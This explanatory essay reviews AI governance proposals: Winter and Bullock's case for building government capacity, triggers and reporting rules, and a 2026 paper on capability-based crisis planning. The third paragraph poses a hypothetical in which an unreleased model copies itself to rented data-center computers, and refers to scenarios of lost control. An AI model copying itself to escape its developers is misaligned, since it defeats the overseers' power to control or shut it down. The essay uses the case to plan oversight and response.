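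In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years. They want governments to spend heavily on this capacity now while demanding little of companies. Their proposals include reports to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, better pay for technical staff and more money for public testing. Britain's AI Security Institute already receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. The burden on companies could be small, since Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

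Winter and Bullock recommend triggers, in the form of if-then rules, as one kind of flexible law. They want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models count, because an agency can change a definition faster. They also address the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that the powers on their list are mostly for gathering information, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, which a government could use against its opponents. That limit is sensible, but it leaves open who could stop a dangerous system in an emergency.

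*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such gaps. Britain's official risk assessment leaves out new risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, which could exclude the worst AI accidents. The paper's method is to start with a scenario and list what the government would have to be able to do. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers in a commercial data center, someone would have to notice, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the data center shut the model down. In a small trial, the researchers rated 13 government capabilities against a set of scenarios. Some scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. The ratings are preliminary,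 but planners can use the method without agreeing on how likely a scenario is.

Mengesha and colleagues also warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. Preparation reduces this risk, because a government that has already chosen which agency will act and what legal power it will use can take a modest first step while the dispute continues.

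Capacity does not replace the trigger, though. An agency can be ready to act and never do so, as happened with NHTSA after the Tempe crash, and a trigger can be met when a government has nobody to carry out the response. Legislatures could start by requiring regular reports on incidents and on how much companies use their models, both internally and publicly. Handling these reports would give staff experience, and the figures would help them set the first thresholds and later correct them.
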